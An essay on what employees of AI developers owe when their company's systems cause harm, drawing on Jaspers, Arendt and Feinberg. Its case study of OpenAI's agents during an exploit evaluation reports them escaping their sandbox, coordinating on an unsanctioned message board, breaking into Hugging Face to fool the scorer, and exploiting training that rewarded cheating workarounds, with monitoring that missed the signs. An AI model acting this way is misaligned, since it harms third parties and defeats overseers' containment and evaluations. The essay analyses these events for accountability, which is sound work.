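# What employees of AI developers owe when their company's systems cause harm

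## Guilt and responsibility by membership

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. When one of these models harms people, most of the company's researchers and engineers will have had no say in the decision that led to the harm, and could not have stopped it alone. Whether they still owe something afterwards, such as speaking out, resigning or helping to repair the damage, is a question in the ethics of organisations that is much older than AI. Much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from the debate over Germany after 1945, when philosophers tried to say what millions of citizens owed for crimes that most of them had not personally committed.

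Suppose an infrastructure engineer at such a company schedules training jobs, replaces failed machines and looks after the storage. Managers in another department waive a safety test and release a model, which gives dangerous medical advice that puts several strangers in hospital. The engineer didn't know about the waiver, had no authority over the release, and learns about the injuries from the news. What others may blame her for is a separate question from what they may ask her to do, though the two are easily confused. Even if she deserves no blame, it doesn't follow that nothing may be asked of her.

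Culpable guilt is blameworthiness for one's own wrongful act or omission. The usual account sets four conditions: the person did something wrong or failed to do something she ought to have done; her conduct contributed to the harm; she knew enough about what she was doing, or should have known; and she had enough control to act otherwise. Philosophers differ over how strict the conditions should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) reports the version of Christian List and Philip Pettit, who require a grave matter, full knowledge of guilt and full consent of the will, and who think that some groups can meet these conditions. It also quotes H. D. Lewis, who held in 1948 that nobody is morally guilty except for conduct he himself considered wrong. Lewis's rule would clear an engineer who saw an alarming result and never gave it a thought, but the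 usual account would not, because it also counts what she should have known.

In the case as described, she meets at most one condition: she contributed, but only in the weak sense that the model could not have existed without working machines. Keeping servers running is not wrong in itself, and she had neither the knowledge nor the control. If the failed test run had passed through her systems, and she had read the log and kept quiet, she might well be guilty of an omission, whatever her job title.

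Associative responsibility means being answerable for what a group did because one belongs to it, whether or not one was personally at fault. The phrase is not a settled technical term. It is a label for several theories, and they disagree about which feature of belonging makes a member answerable. Dinsmore, in *Collective Responsibility and the Responsibility to Protect*, compares four theories about citizens and their states:

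- Farid Abdel-Nour starts from pride. Someone who takes pride in the nation's achievements also takes on responsibility for the harm done by the actions that produced them, and for no more than that.
- George Klosko starts from the public goods that people need for a satisfactory life and that only a state can provide.
- John Parrish starts from authorisation. The state acts in its citizens' name, gives them some part in its decisions and supplies them with benefits, so an American who voted against the Bush administration is still more responsible for the Iraq war than a French citizen who supported it.
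- Hannah Arendt starts from the world that people share, whether or not they ever consented to share it.

These theories have different implications when applied to a company. On Abdel-Nour's theory, an engineer who boasts about the model is answerable, while a colleague who regards it as a pay cheque may not be. On Parrish's, responsibility depends a good deal on how much say the staff have. "You are responsible as a member" is therefore an incomplete argument, and the engineer is entitled to ask what about her membership makes her responsible.

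### Jaspers's four kinds of guilt

The separation of guilt from membership comes mainly from Karl Jaspers, one of the founders of existentialism. In *The Question of German Guilt* (1946), which grew out of lectures he gave at Heidelberg in the first winter after the war, he asked whether the German people were guilty and answered that the word "guilt" covered four different things. The table draws on the book's scheme and on the passages quoted from it in *On Metaphysical Guilt and Infinite Responsibility* (Saldukaitytė, 2022).

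| Kind of guilt | What it consists in | Who judges | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Provable acts that break unequivocal laws | A court, in formal proceedings | Punishment |
| Political | Being a citizen of a state that did wrong | The victor | Bearing the consequences, reparations among them |
| Moral | One's own deeds, including those done under orders | One's own conscience, perhaps in talk with friends | A change in the person, without which Jaspers expected no change in German society |
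| Metaphysical | Failing to do all one could against injustice, given the solidarity among human beings | No other person | A transformed consciousness of oneself before God |

Political guilt is the closest of these to associative responsibility, and it doesn't require a bad act. In *The Question of German Guilt*, Jaspers bases it on the idea that everybody is co-responsible for the way he is governed. He makes the victor its judge, which reflects the situation in 1945, when the Allies could exact reparations from Germany and decide what Germans had to bear. Courts and regulators can make an AI company pay, but no comparable authority decides what its employees must bear. If they have such a burden, somebody will have to work out its size by argument.

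Moral guilt covers more than crime. Following orders does not excuse it, and Jaspers thought that moral failings create the conditions in which crime and political guilt arise. A department where nobody asks what the tests found would be a small example of such conditions. An engineer who helped make it that way bears some moral guilt, even if no court would try her for it.

Metaphysical guilt is the most demanding kind and the least useful for working out duties. Jaspers had in mind someone present at the murder of others who did not risk his life to prevent it. Such a person, he wrote, feels guilty in a way that law, politics and morality cannot adequately capture, and people wholly free of such guilt would be angels. Saldukaitytė objects that the guilty person only comes to terms with his own existence, and that Jaspers does not say what he owes to anyone else. The engineer might lie awake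 over the strangers in hospital and be the better for it without helping them.

Jaspers returned to the subject in *The Criminal State and German Responsibility*, a 1965 conversation with Rudolf Augstein, the publisher of the weekly *Der Spiegel*. He says that most Germans had failed to make clear to themselves what kind of state they lived in, and that in most such cases he would speak only of political liability. Augstein then asks whether a transport ministry official who supplied freight cars on request, which were used to carry Jews to be gassed, is guiltier than the majority of the people. Jaspers answers that one can accuse and condemn a man only as an individual, never for his membership in an organisation, and that one must establish what this man did and what he knew. If he knew, acting in an official capacity does not lessen his guilt. Jaspers also rejects fear as an excuse, because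 he knew of nobody whose refusal to take part in murder had put his life in danger. People who refused had risked their careers and their comfort.

The official supplies machinery to others who decide how to use it, which is roughly the engineer's position. But the comparison is limited, because Jaspers relies heavily on the premise that the Nazi state was criminal in principle and that everyone was in a position to know it. He distinguishes such a state sharply from one that merely commits crimes. A company that sells a lawful product and injures people through carelessness fits neither description. Jaspers's method of determining what each person did and knew, and treating membership as a separate matter, still applies.

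### Arendt on why guilt stays personal

Hannah Arendt, a political theorist and former student of Jaspers, separated guilt from responsibility more sharply than he did. *Collective Responsibility*, a paper published in 1987 after her death, argues that guilt is strictly personal, and that it always singles someone out and refers to an act. Responsibility need not refer to a person's own act, because people can be liable for things they have not done. On her view, someone who claims to feel guilty for the sins of his fathers or his nation is speaking metaphorically.

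According to *Guilty Subjects and Political Responsibility*, Arendt and Jaspers agree that citizens, as members of a state, owe reparations to those it has wronged, and that this liability implies no moral blame. But they disagree about what to call guilt. By Arendt's test, much of what Jaspers calls political and metaphysical guilt is not guilt.

Arendt was strict about the word "guilt" because "Where all are guilty, nobody is." *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, a lecture that the *Montréal Review* reprinted in 2023, describes how people in post-war Germany who were quite innocent assured one another how guilty they felt, while very few of the criminals showed any remorse. The general confession whitewashed those who had actually done something. Arendt saw the same confusion in a justice minister who argued against extending the time limit for prosecuting Nazi murders because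 hunting for murderers would make the other Germans complacent.

After a company's AI system causes harm, the chief executive might write to all staff that "we all failed". An engineer might agree because it seems decent, and the manager who waived the test could then escape individual blame.

Arendt makes two claims that need different support. Her conceptual claim is that guilt attaches to acts, so a person who did not act cannot be guilty. Her claim about effects is that the culprits escape when people ignore this. Taken literally, her slogan is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes Michael Zimmerman's case of several people who push a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle. Adding another pusher does not reduce the responsibility of the rest, since there was never a fixed amount to share, and it makes sense to call all of them guilty.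 Her conceptual claim still holds because she was thinking of people who had not pushed. Her claim about effects rests on what she observed in one country. It is plausible, but a company can admit a shared failure and also find out who waived the test.

Treating guilt as personal does not make it easy to escape. At the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organised deportations to the death camps, the defence argued that he was a small cog. Arendt grants that this may be accurate as political science, since a bureaucracy depends on expendable people and somebody else could have done his work. She thinks it is irrelevant in a courtroom, because the court tries a person and can ask him why he became a cog or went on being one. The court can consider the system only as a possible mitigating circumstance. So the engineer cannot clear herself by saying "I only ran the servers", because her innocence depends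 on what she did and knew.

Herzog stresses in *Hannah Arendt's Concept of Responsibility* how far Arendt separated responsibility from guilt. Responsibility in Arendt's sense is political, has no moral connotation, and presupposes a membership that no voluntary act can dissolve. A job is not such a membership, because an employee can quit. Anyone who uses Arendt's distinction to argue that an employee has a *moral* duty because she belongs to the company is adding something to it.

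### Feinberg and liability without fault

Arendt's paper replied to the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, whose own "Collective Responsibility" appeared in 1968. She endorses his view that a member who answers for the group answers for other people's acts, which is possible with responsibility but not with guilt. Feinberg listed the ways a group can be liable, meaning exposed to a penalty or a demand for payment.

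In the first arrangement, a whole group answers for the fault of one or a few members. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feinberg thought that this normally goes with strong solidarity, in which members have many interests in common, the well-being of each depends on the well-being of all, and emotional ties lead them to share harms as well as goods. The encyclopedia's examples vary widely. Clans in harsh parts of central Asia accept punishment for what one member has done. Parents can be legally liable for the acts of their minor children. The US Navy sometimes cancels shore leave for all the enlisted sailors on a ship because several of them misbehaved, which damages morale and usually doesn't work. An AI company looks more like the ship than the clan. Its staff may hold shares and want the firm to do well, but they come and go, and few of them depend on one another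 for survival.

In Feinberg's second arrangement, everyone shares a fault, but only some cause harm through it. Suppose many people drive home drunk and one of them hits a pedestrian. He alone is guilty of the injury, but he is not necessarily more at fault as a person than those who got home safely. Engineers at a rival developer that skips the same test, and has so far hurt nobody, are like the drivers who got home safely. They are not guilty of any injury, but that gives them no grounds to think themselves better than the engineers whose system caused one.

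In the third arrangement, every member contributes a fault of their own, so each bears ordinary culpable guilt. In the fourth, which is contested, the group itself is at fault, and the fault does not divide among its members. Peter French, whom the same encyclopedia discusses, argues that organisations with settled decision procedures can bear responsibility in this way. A release process that developed piecemeal, and that no individual designed badly, might have a fault of this kind.

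Even if French is right that the company is blameworthy, his account places the responsibility on the organisation and doesn't show that the engineer, or any other member, owes anything. Theories of associative responsibility try to explain why members owe something when their organisation does wrong. Those who hold that only personal fault can make someone answerable deny that the organisation's wrongdoing alone creates any such obligation.

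### Looking back and looking forward

Distinguishing two senses of "responsible" reduces the disagreement. Backward-looking responsibility concerns who caused a harm, who deserves blame for it, and who should apologize. Forward-looking responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concerns what someone can be expected to do to remedy the harm and prevent another.

There are more grounds for assigning someone a task than for blaming them. Having caused the harm is one ground, being well placed to help is another, and fairness may also matter. For example, the engineer may be the only person who can recover the deleted test logs, and investigators could reasonably ask her to do so without suggesting that she did anything wrong. A forward-looking duty like this need not be associative, since an outside contractor with the same access would have much the same reason to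 help. A defender of responsibility by membership therefore has to show that belonging to the company adds a reason to help beyond being able to.

Guilt also creates obligations for the future, since a person who wrongfully injured someone normally owes compensation as well as regret. Apology is a harder case because it concerns past conduct, and someone with no fault to confess may be unable to offer one.

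People can also be legally responsible for harm without being morally responsible, and vice versa. The parents who pay for a window their child broke may have done nothing wrong. Dinsmore reports that liberal theorists of collective responsibility accept that citizens can be morally responsible for what their state does without being legally liable for it. English and American law generally holds employers liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, but has no general rule that holds employees liable for their employer's wrongs. If a company lawyer tells the engineer that she is not legally liable, she may still be morally responsible.

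All these distinctions can be abused. Lieb (2021), a study of contemporary reactions to Jaspers's book, finds that the book received little notice after the war and that Germans welcomed its categories less as a call to admit their own guilt than as a way to deflect a supposed charge of collective guilt. Arendt had worried about people who confessed to too much, but here people used the sorting of guilt into kinds as an excuse, and employees could do the same. An engineer who did see the failed test might announce that she accepts her share of responsibility as a member of the company. This sounds honorable, she gives up very little by saying it, and it may stop people from asking what she read in the log.

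## Three kinds of harm from AI systems

The hospital example is imaginary, so it could specify who was hurt, what caused the harm and who was at fault. In real cases, some of these facts may be unknown or disputed. When OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim and the cause soon became clear, but what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand is still coming out. When families sue over suicides, the victim is known but the cause is disputed. AI may be keeping some young people from finding a first job, but nobody can say which ones. More capable systems might cause a catastrophe, but this has not happened, so there are no victims so far.

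### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that other people publish and download. The intruders were AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own by running commands and using software. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a program. The company runs such tests to learn what a model can do and which safeguards it needs. It switches off some of the usual safeguards for these tests because they would hide part of the model's ability. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment.

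In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI writes that agents got out onto the public internet on July 8 and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. They ran their own code on 41 servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and no sign of tampering with the company's public models. The agents also took over a program run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used passwords and keys that other people had left exposed online. A few days later, agents also gained deep access to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

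The best evidence on the scale is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and transcripts. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

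No human ordered the attack. It arose partly from the test itself, because some of the exercises may have no solution. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. According to METR, the agents soon found a way to produce the answers without doing the exercises, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put such a check in place. Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway.

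OpenAI traces the behaviour back to training. The model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. In some training tasks the proper tools were missing or broken, and agents earned rewards for improper workarounds. One agent that had to recreate a hidden program got hold of the original, copied it and received full credit. Such probing became more frequent over one of the training runs. So the people who wrote those tasks, chose persistence as a goal or set up the evaluation all contributed causally, though they may have done nothing that looked wrong at the time. Many other employees, such as those working on unrelated products, contributed less than the engineer who looked after the servers.

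As for what people knew, OpenAI's report contains a rough chronology:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On July 5, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They took it offline and closed some gaps, and the cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.
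- On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.
- On July 20, after a further alarm, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were behind the break-in. It said so publicly the next day.

These facts support the verdict in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. It is harder to say who was at fault. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the monitoring systems never alerted the researchers conducting the evaluation. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July. The on-call staff of June 27 knew more than most and could have advised stopping the run. But they were looking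 at odd traffic inside the company's own network, two weeks before anyone outside the company lost anything. Several people each had some of the evidence, and it isn't clear that anyone combined it.

Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, report that two employees wrote to top executives months before the break-in, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. DT Next's fuller reprint, under the same title, includes the reply that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. Employees also told the reporters that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. A spokesman replied that OpenAI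 takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

The employees are anonymous, but the reporters saw the messages, so it is hard to doubt that a warning reached the company's leaders. It is less certain that heeding the warning would have prevented the break-in, though OpenAI's own report provides some support for this. The company now monitors the models' written reasoning, which is close to what the two employees had asked for, and says this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

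Other complaints about security at OpenAI are less relevant to the case. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* describes staff who told leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could access the company's technology too easily. Worrying about spies did not mean that an employee knew a model under test might attack someone else.

Most of what the public knows about the staff comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how the story is told. METR's agreement with the company did not cover the safeguards, the training or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, so METR can confirm what the agents did but not what the managers knew. Public authorities may find out more. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI. In *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, CBS News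 reports that the Federal Trade Commission said it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers.

### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

At Hugging Face nobody disputes that the agents did it. In the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, that is the main thing in dispute.

Megan Garcia brought the first widely known case in October 2024, when she sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google. Her fourteen-year-old son had killed himself after months of talking to characters on the service, which lets users converse with invented personalities. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go forward and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the companies and several families, including Garcia's, told the courts that they had agreed to settle, which would end her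 case without a ruling on whether the chatbot caused her son's death.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in a California court in August 2025, after their sixteen-year-old son died. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and drew him away from people who could have helped. In November 2025, OpenAI denied causing the death. It said the boy had been at risk for years before he used the product, that ChatGPT had pointed him to help more than a hundred times, and that he had broken the terms of use. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed that month, some over suicides and others over delusions and breakdowns. By January 2026, no court had ruled on whether a chatbot caused any of these deaths.

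It is generally hard to show that a chatbot caused a suicide. Suicide usually has several causes, and a person may seek out a chatbot because they are already in despair, so a family has to argue about what would have happened without it. The transcripts help because they preserve what the model wrote. A reply that discouraged a boy from confiding in his mother would be bad even if he would have died anyway, so a developer could have done wrong by building a system that writes such replies.

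The Raines' complaint is unusual because its defendants include employees below the chief executive. The family is suing up to ten unnamed employees who, it alleges, took part in or approved a decision to cut short the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model their son used. If a court accepted that allegation, those employees would be in the same position as the manager who waived the test. The family also alleges that OpenAI's automated systems flagged hundreds of their son's messages for self-harm and that the flags led to no action. A company's computers can thus hold a record of danger that no employee has read, in which case it would be odd to say that the staff knew of the danger.

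Employees did know, at least later, that the problem was common. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had also admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Both statements came after the deaths in these two cases, so they are better evidence of what employees knew afterward than of what they knew at the time.

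### Jobs that young people do not get

An employer's decision not to advertise a job leaves no transcript, so the evidence on entry-level work is statistical. The best-known study uses payroll records.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, economists at Stanford, published the first version in August 2025 as *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, then used monthly records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to track employment by age from late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. They adjusted for changes affecting each firm as a whole, so that they wouldn't mistake a firm's bad year for an effect of AI. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations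 had held steady or grown.

In their August 2026 update, the gap for young workers has grown to 19%, although its title begins "No Widespread Displacement". The gap would be the same if young people's employment in exposed jobs had stayed flat while it grew by about 23% elsewhere, so the figure does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Much of the harm, if there is any, may be hiring that did not happen.

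Lambert and Schindler attribute the gap to remote work instead. This is a serious rival explanation because the jobs that a language model can do are largely desk jobs that people can do from home. If employers hire fewer beginners when nobody is in the office to teach them, young people will do worse in the same occupations that rank as exposed to AI. Controlling for how well each firm is doing does not remove the problem, since the same firm may have programmers who work at home and warehouse staff who cannot.

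Wu, writing in September 2026, found no spike in graduate unemployment. This counts against the more alarming accounts but is compatible with the payroll figures, because unemployment statistics count only people who have no work and are looking for it. A graduate who wanted to write software but now manages a shop counts as employed, as does one who took a worse-paid job after a year of applications. The evidence so far makes it reasonable to think that young people have fallen behind in certain occupations and that AI may be part of the reason, though it is unclear how large a part.

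Even if AI explains the whole gap, managers at thousands of other firms would still have made most of the decisions to buy a tool and hire fewer juniors. Engineers at several competing developers each improved the tool slightly, and together they made it worth buying. None of them could name a person who missed out on a job because of their work. But they can't claim complete ignorance, because their own chief executives have publicly discussed the effect on jobs. In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

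It is also unclear whether anybody has been wronged. New machines have put people out of work for centuries, and few people think the engineers who designed the word processor owed something to each typist. A defender of the AI companies can accept every number in the payroll study and still call the effect on jobs ordinary competition. That defence does not apply to the break-in, because nobody may enter another company's servers without permission, however useful the result.

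### A catastrophe that has not happened

More than a hundred experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February with the backing of some thirty governments. The dangers it discusses include people using AI to help make biological weapons, and a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. According to the report, experts disagree widely on how likely a loss of control is. The report concludes that the systems of the time lacked the necessary abilities but were getting better at some of them, such as working for long periods without supervision.

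This is the most cautious of the well-known statements of the risk, which is why it is useful here. Some employees of AI companies have published much more alarming estimates. Yet even this report acknowledges that a very large harm is possible and that nobody can reliably quantify it.

Five months later, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a collective of AI agents attacking others without authorisation. The break-in was not a catastrophe, and the agents were only trying to pass an evaluation. But they escaped an environment built to contain them and worked together on a scale nobody had planned, and OpenAI took a week to notice what they had done to another company. There is now less reason than in February to doubt that agents can do such things. The incident is much weaker evidence that agents could become impossible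 to stop, since OpenAI stopped these by shutting down the evaluations and restricting access to the model.

In the hospital case, the engineer learned of the injuries too late to prevent them. Someone who trains frontier models today has read about the danger and may still be able to reduce it, but there is no injured person she could owe an apology or compensation, and there may never be one. If the catastrophe does happen, the cause may be a model that another company builds years from now, using methods she helped develop.

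| Case | Victims | Cause | Time lag | What staff knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face; a Modal customer; people whose exposed credentials the agents used | Established: OpenAI's agents did it, and faults in training and testing contributed | About six weeks from the warning signs of late May to the break-in, and another week until OpenAI realised | One team saw early signs; on-call staff let a suspicious run continue; executives had a general warning about monitoring |
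| Suicides after chatbot use | Named individuals and their families | Contested; no court ruling on it by January 2026 | Months of conversation before a death | By late 2025, that many users talk about suicide; what they knew before the deaths is in dispute |
| Loss of entry-level jobs | Workers in their early twenties, none of whom anyone can identify | Disputed between AI and remote work | Several years, and continuing | Public forecasts, but nothing about any particular person |
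| Catastrophe from more capable systems | Nobody yet; possibly a great many people | Hypothetical | Unknown; it may never happen | That experts take the risk seriously and disagree about its size |

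## The view that only personal fault makes an employee answerable

In all these cases, staff differed in what they knew and in what they could have done about it. On one view, called here the fault principle, those differences determine who is answerable. An employee answers for a harm only if she is at fault, and then only for her own part. H. D. Lewis defended this principle in 1948 against theologians who taught that all human beings share in one another's sins, and against loose talk of Germany's war guilt. Jan Narveson defended a version in 2002, arguing that only individuals can literally bear full responsibility.

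### Why blame should follow conduct

The first argument is about fairness. Lewis considers a Prime Minister who announces that he will take the blame for something his Chief of Staff did. He may have to resign, and people may admire him for it, but Lewis thinks he cannot take on the moral blame, because that would mean somebody else's choice had made him a worse person. Suppose the infrastructure engineer was asleep when the manager waived the safety test. If guilt passed between colleagues, the manager's decision would have made her a worse person while she slept.

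The fault principle is more plausible if it counts carelessness as a fault. Some defenders make a stronger claim than they need to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Stephen Sverdlik, who thinks it unfair to blame anyone for a result they did not intend. Taken strictly, this would excuse a driver who was reading a text message and hit a cyclist.

Collective blame also treats people as interchangeable. A teacher who cannot find out which pupils misbehaved may punish the whole class, and Lewis allows that such measures are sometimes necessary. But the punishment is meant to keep order, and it doesn't show that the quiet pupils did anything wrong. Liberal philosophers often use John Rawls's phrase "the separateness of persons" to make the point that justice requires considering each individual's own actions. If one researcher argued against a release and another pushed for it, blaming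 them equally ignores the most important fact about them.

Lewis thinks that shared guilt would wipe out moral distinctions, since everyone would be implicated in everything. This is an exaggeration. Someone can believe that all members of a group share a burden and that some of them are also individually guilty. Jaspers, for example, held that all citizens shared political guilt and still thought some of them were criminals.

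The third argument, which Arendt also made, is that collective blame helps wrongdoers evade personal blame. Radenovic (2024) discusses a group of people who calmly watch someone drown. If responsibility "divides" among them, each can tell himself that he wasn't the only one there. But as with Zimmerman's boulder, the presence of the others doesn't reduce his responsibility.

Lewis makes a similar point about a burglary. A hardened thief carries it out with a reluctant novice. An acquaintance with a grudge against the victim tells them how to get in, somebody else covers their escape, and a fifth person sells the goods. Lewis thinks that these are five separate wrongs, each with its own degree of guilt, although people say that all five share responsibility for the crime. He thinks the acquaintance, who never entered the house, may be the worst of them. An investigator who applied this view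 to the break-in at Hugging Face would ask separately about the people who wrote the training tasks, the on-call staff who let a suspicious run continue, and the executives who received a warning about monitoring, and might find that some of them did nothing wrong.

Narveson would apportion blame according to what each individual contributed. This is compatible with Radenovic's point, because a person's share doesn't depend on the size of the group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Narveson also thinks responsibility is greatest where people can both join and leave a group as they like, and weakest where they can do neither. A job at an AI company is near the voluntary end. Even so, on this view the employee's decision to join or stay, given what she knew at the time, is what makes her responsible.

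Blameless people still have duties under the fault principle. Lewis insists that everyone has extensive duties towards other people, which would apply to the engineer who can recover the deleted test logs. But he denies that her colleagues' wrongdoing can make her guilty.

### Four employees

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) applies much the same conditions to work on AI as the usual account of guilt does: causation, control, foresight and a lapse in duty or care. By these conditions, four people at the company that released the dangerous medical model differ greatly in their guilt.

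The release manager who waived the test is the easiest case. He knew about the waiver and could have refused to sign it. He might say his superiors ordered him to ship on time. Porter and colleagues think that nobody's job should combine a deadline with a conflicting duty to keep the product safe, so whoever defined his job may be partly to blame. But this pressure falls well short of duress, and he could still see that the test had not been done.

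A safety evaluator often knows the most about the danger and has no power over the release. If she tests the model properly and sends an accurate report to someone who can act on it, she has probably done what her job requires. She is at fault if she softens the result or files it where she knows nobody will read it. She is also a convenient person to blame. Porter and colleagues describe the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to an accident takes the blame for failures throughout the system. When an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver had been negligent, but only the driver was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures. Blaming individuals therefore does not ensure that the right people are blamed. Defenders of the fault principle can answer that the same conditions should apply to people higher up in the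 company.

The capability researcher, who works on making models more able, did her part months before anyone was hurt. She had real control over how the model learned but could hardly have predicted a particular piece of medical advice. She would be more at fault in a case like the one at OpenAI, where training rewarded agents for improper workarounds. If she saw an agent get full credit by cheating and left the task unchanged, she could foresee more cheating, even if she could not foresee where.

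The recruiter contributed to the harm only by finding people who built the model. She had no control over the release and no reason to know about the test. She does control what she tells candidates, and if she assures them that every model undergoes full safety testing when she knows this is false, she wrongs them. That doesn't make her guilty of the patients' injuries.

### Culpable ignorance

Three of these four could try to plead ignorance. Lewis holds that unavoidable ignorance excuses a person. Ignorance is culpable when the person could and should have avoided it. The fault is then her earlier choice not to open the report or ask the question, and she may be to blame for what followed even if she knew nothing by the time of the harm.

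An employee ought to have made the inquiries that a reasonable person in her position would make, a standard known as due diligence. She should inquire further when the possible harm is grave, when there have been warning signs, and when finding out is easy. A researcher who can read the evaluation results in five minutes has little excuse for not reading them, while an employee whose company withholds them has a better excuse, although she may have reason to ask why she can't see them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions work by Säde Hormio on how organisations create and maintain ignorance within their own structure. If managers keep staff from learning about failed tests, the managers bear much of the blame for what staff don't know.

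In 2025, employees of AI companies and their critics argued online about whether the employees were personally at fault. One critic thought they were worse than tobacco workers. He argued that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year while superintelligent AI could kill everyone, and that clever people in the AI industry have already encountered the arguments and heard their own chief executives acknowledge the danger. An Anthropic employee who works on capabilities replied that most staff were ordinary or principled people who did not believe their work had these effects, so taking the job did not usually violate their own principles.

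The Anthropic employee nevertheless conceded that it was reasonable to accuse people at the major AI companies of something like negligence or wilful ignorance, and that this was plausibly the main moral failing of many of them. But the employee thought most people would fail in the same way. Another participant objected that most people never take jobs with so much influence over others, and that anyone who seeks such influence has a duty to use it well.

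The objection is a good one. How most people would act is evidence about character, and it may be a reason to avoid the word "evil", but it doesn't lower the standard of care. A surgeon can't defend himself by showing that the average person would also have skipped the scan.

The critics sometimes treat disagreement as ignorance. An employee who has studied the case for catastrophic risk and finds it weak may be wrong without being negligent. Due diligence requires her to consider the arguments fairly, including those that would cost her money if they were right, but not to reach the critics' conclusion. Outsiders will find it hard to tell an honest sceptic from someone who has avoided thinking about the risk, though being unable to explain what the critics believe or what evidence would change her mind would be a sign of avoidance.

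The same Anthropic employee thought that working there reduced the risk to humanity on balance, but put the chance that this was a horrible and immensely harmful mistake at around 25%. Having estimated the danger, the employee cannot plead ignorance. Under Lewis's rule, people are guilty only of conduct they themselves considered wrong, so this employee is innocent. On the usual account, the employee's guilt depends on whether the belief in a net benefit is well founded and whether it is permissible to impose such a risk on people who have not agreed to it.

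Participants also disagreed about how much checking an employee owes. One held that people who work for a company have a strong obligation to find out whether it is doing serious damage, and then to reduce the danger, leave, or make the risk plain. An AI safety researcher denied having any such obligation in general. He thought that people may sometimes take jobs that threaten their own judgment, and that it had sometimes been good that Anthropic's staff had not pressed its leaders harder. He is right that pressure can be a mistake, since staff can be wrong about what is safe. But an employee can't know whether to press her leaders until she has looked into what they are doing, so his point isn't a reason to reject the duty to look.

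### A release that every reviewer opposed

Careful employees can still produce a bad decision. In *Who Does Wrong When an Organisation Does Wrong?*, the philosopher Stephanie Collins gives the example of a tenure committee with three members. A lecturer must be adequate at teaching, research and service to deserve tenure. Each member thinks he fails at a different one, so all three vote against him, even though a majority finds him adequate at each. Collins assumes that the refusal is unjust.

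The example also works in the other direction. Suppose an AI company may release a model only if it passes tests for misuse, security and reliability. Three reviewers assess the model on all three, and the majority decides each test. They do not vote separately on the release.

| Reviewer | Misuse | Security | Reliability | Own view of the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fail | Pass | Pass | Against |
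| B | Pass | Fail | Pass | Against |
| C | Pass | Pass | Fail | Against |
| Majority | Pass, 2–1 | Pass, 2–1 | Pass, 2–1 | The company releases the model |

Every reviewer thinks the company should hold the model back, but the company releases it. Suppose B was right about security, and criminals use the weakness to steal patients' records. A and C misjudged the evidence, but reasonably. The company has made a serious error, yet it is hard to find anyone in the table who has done wrong.

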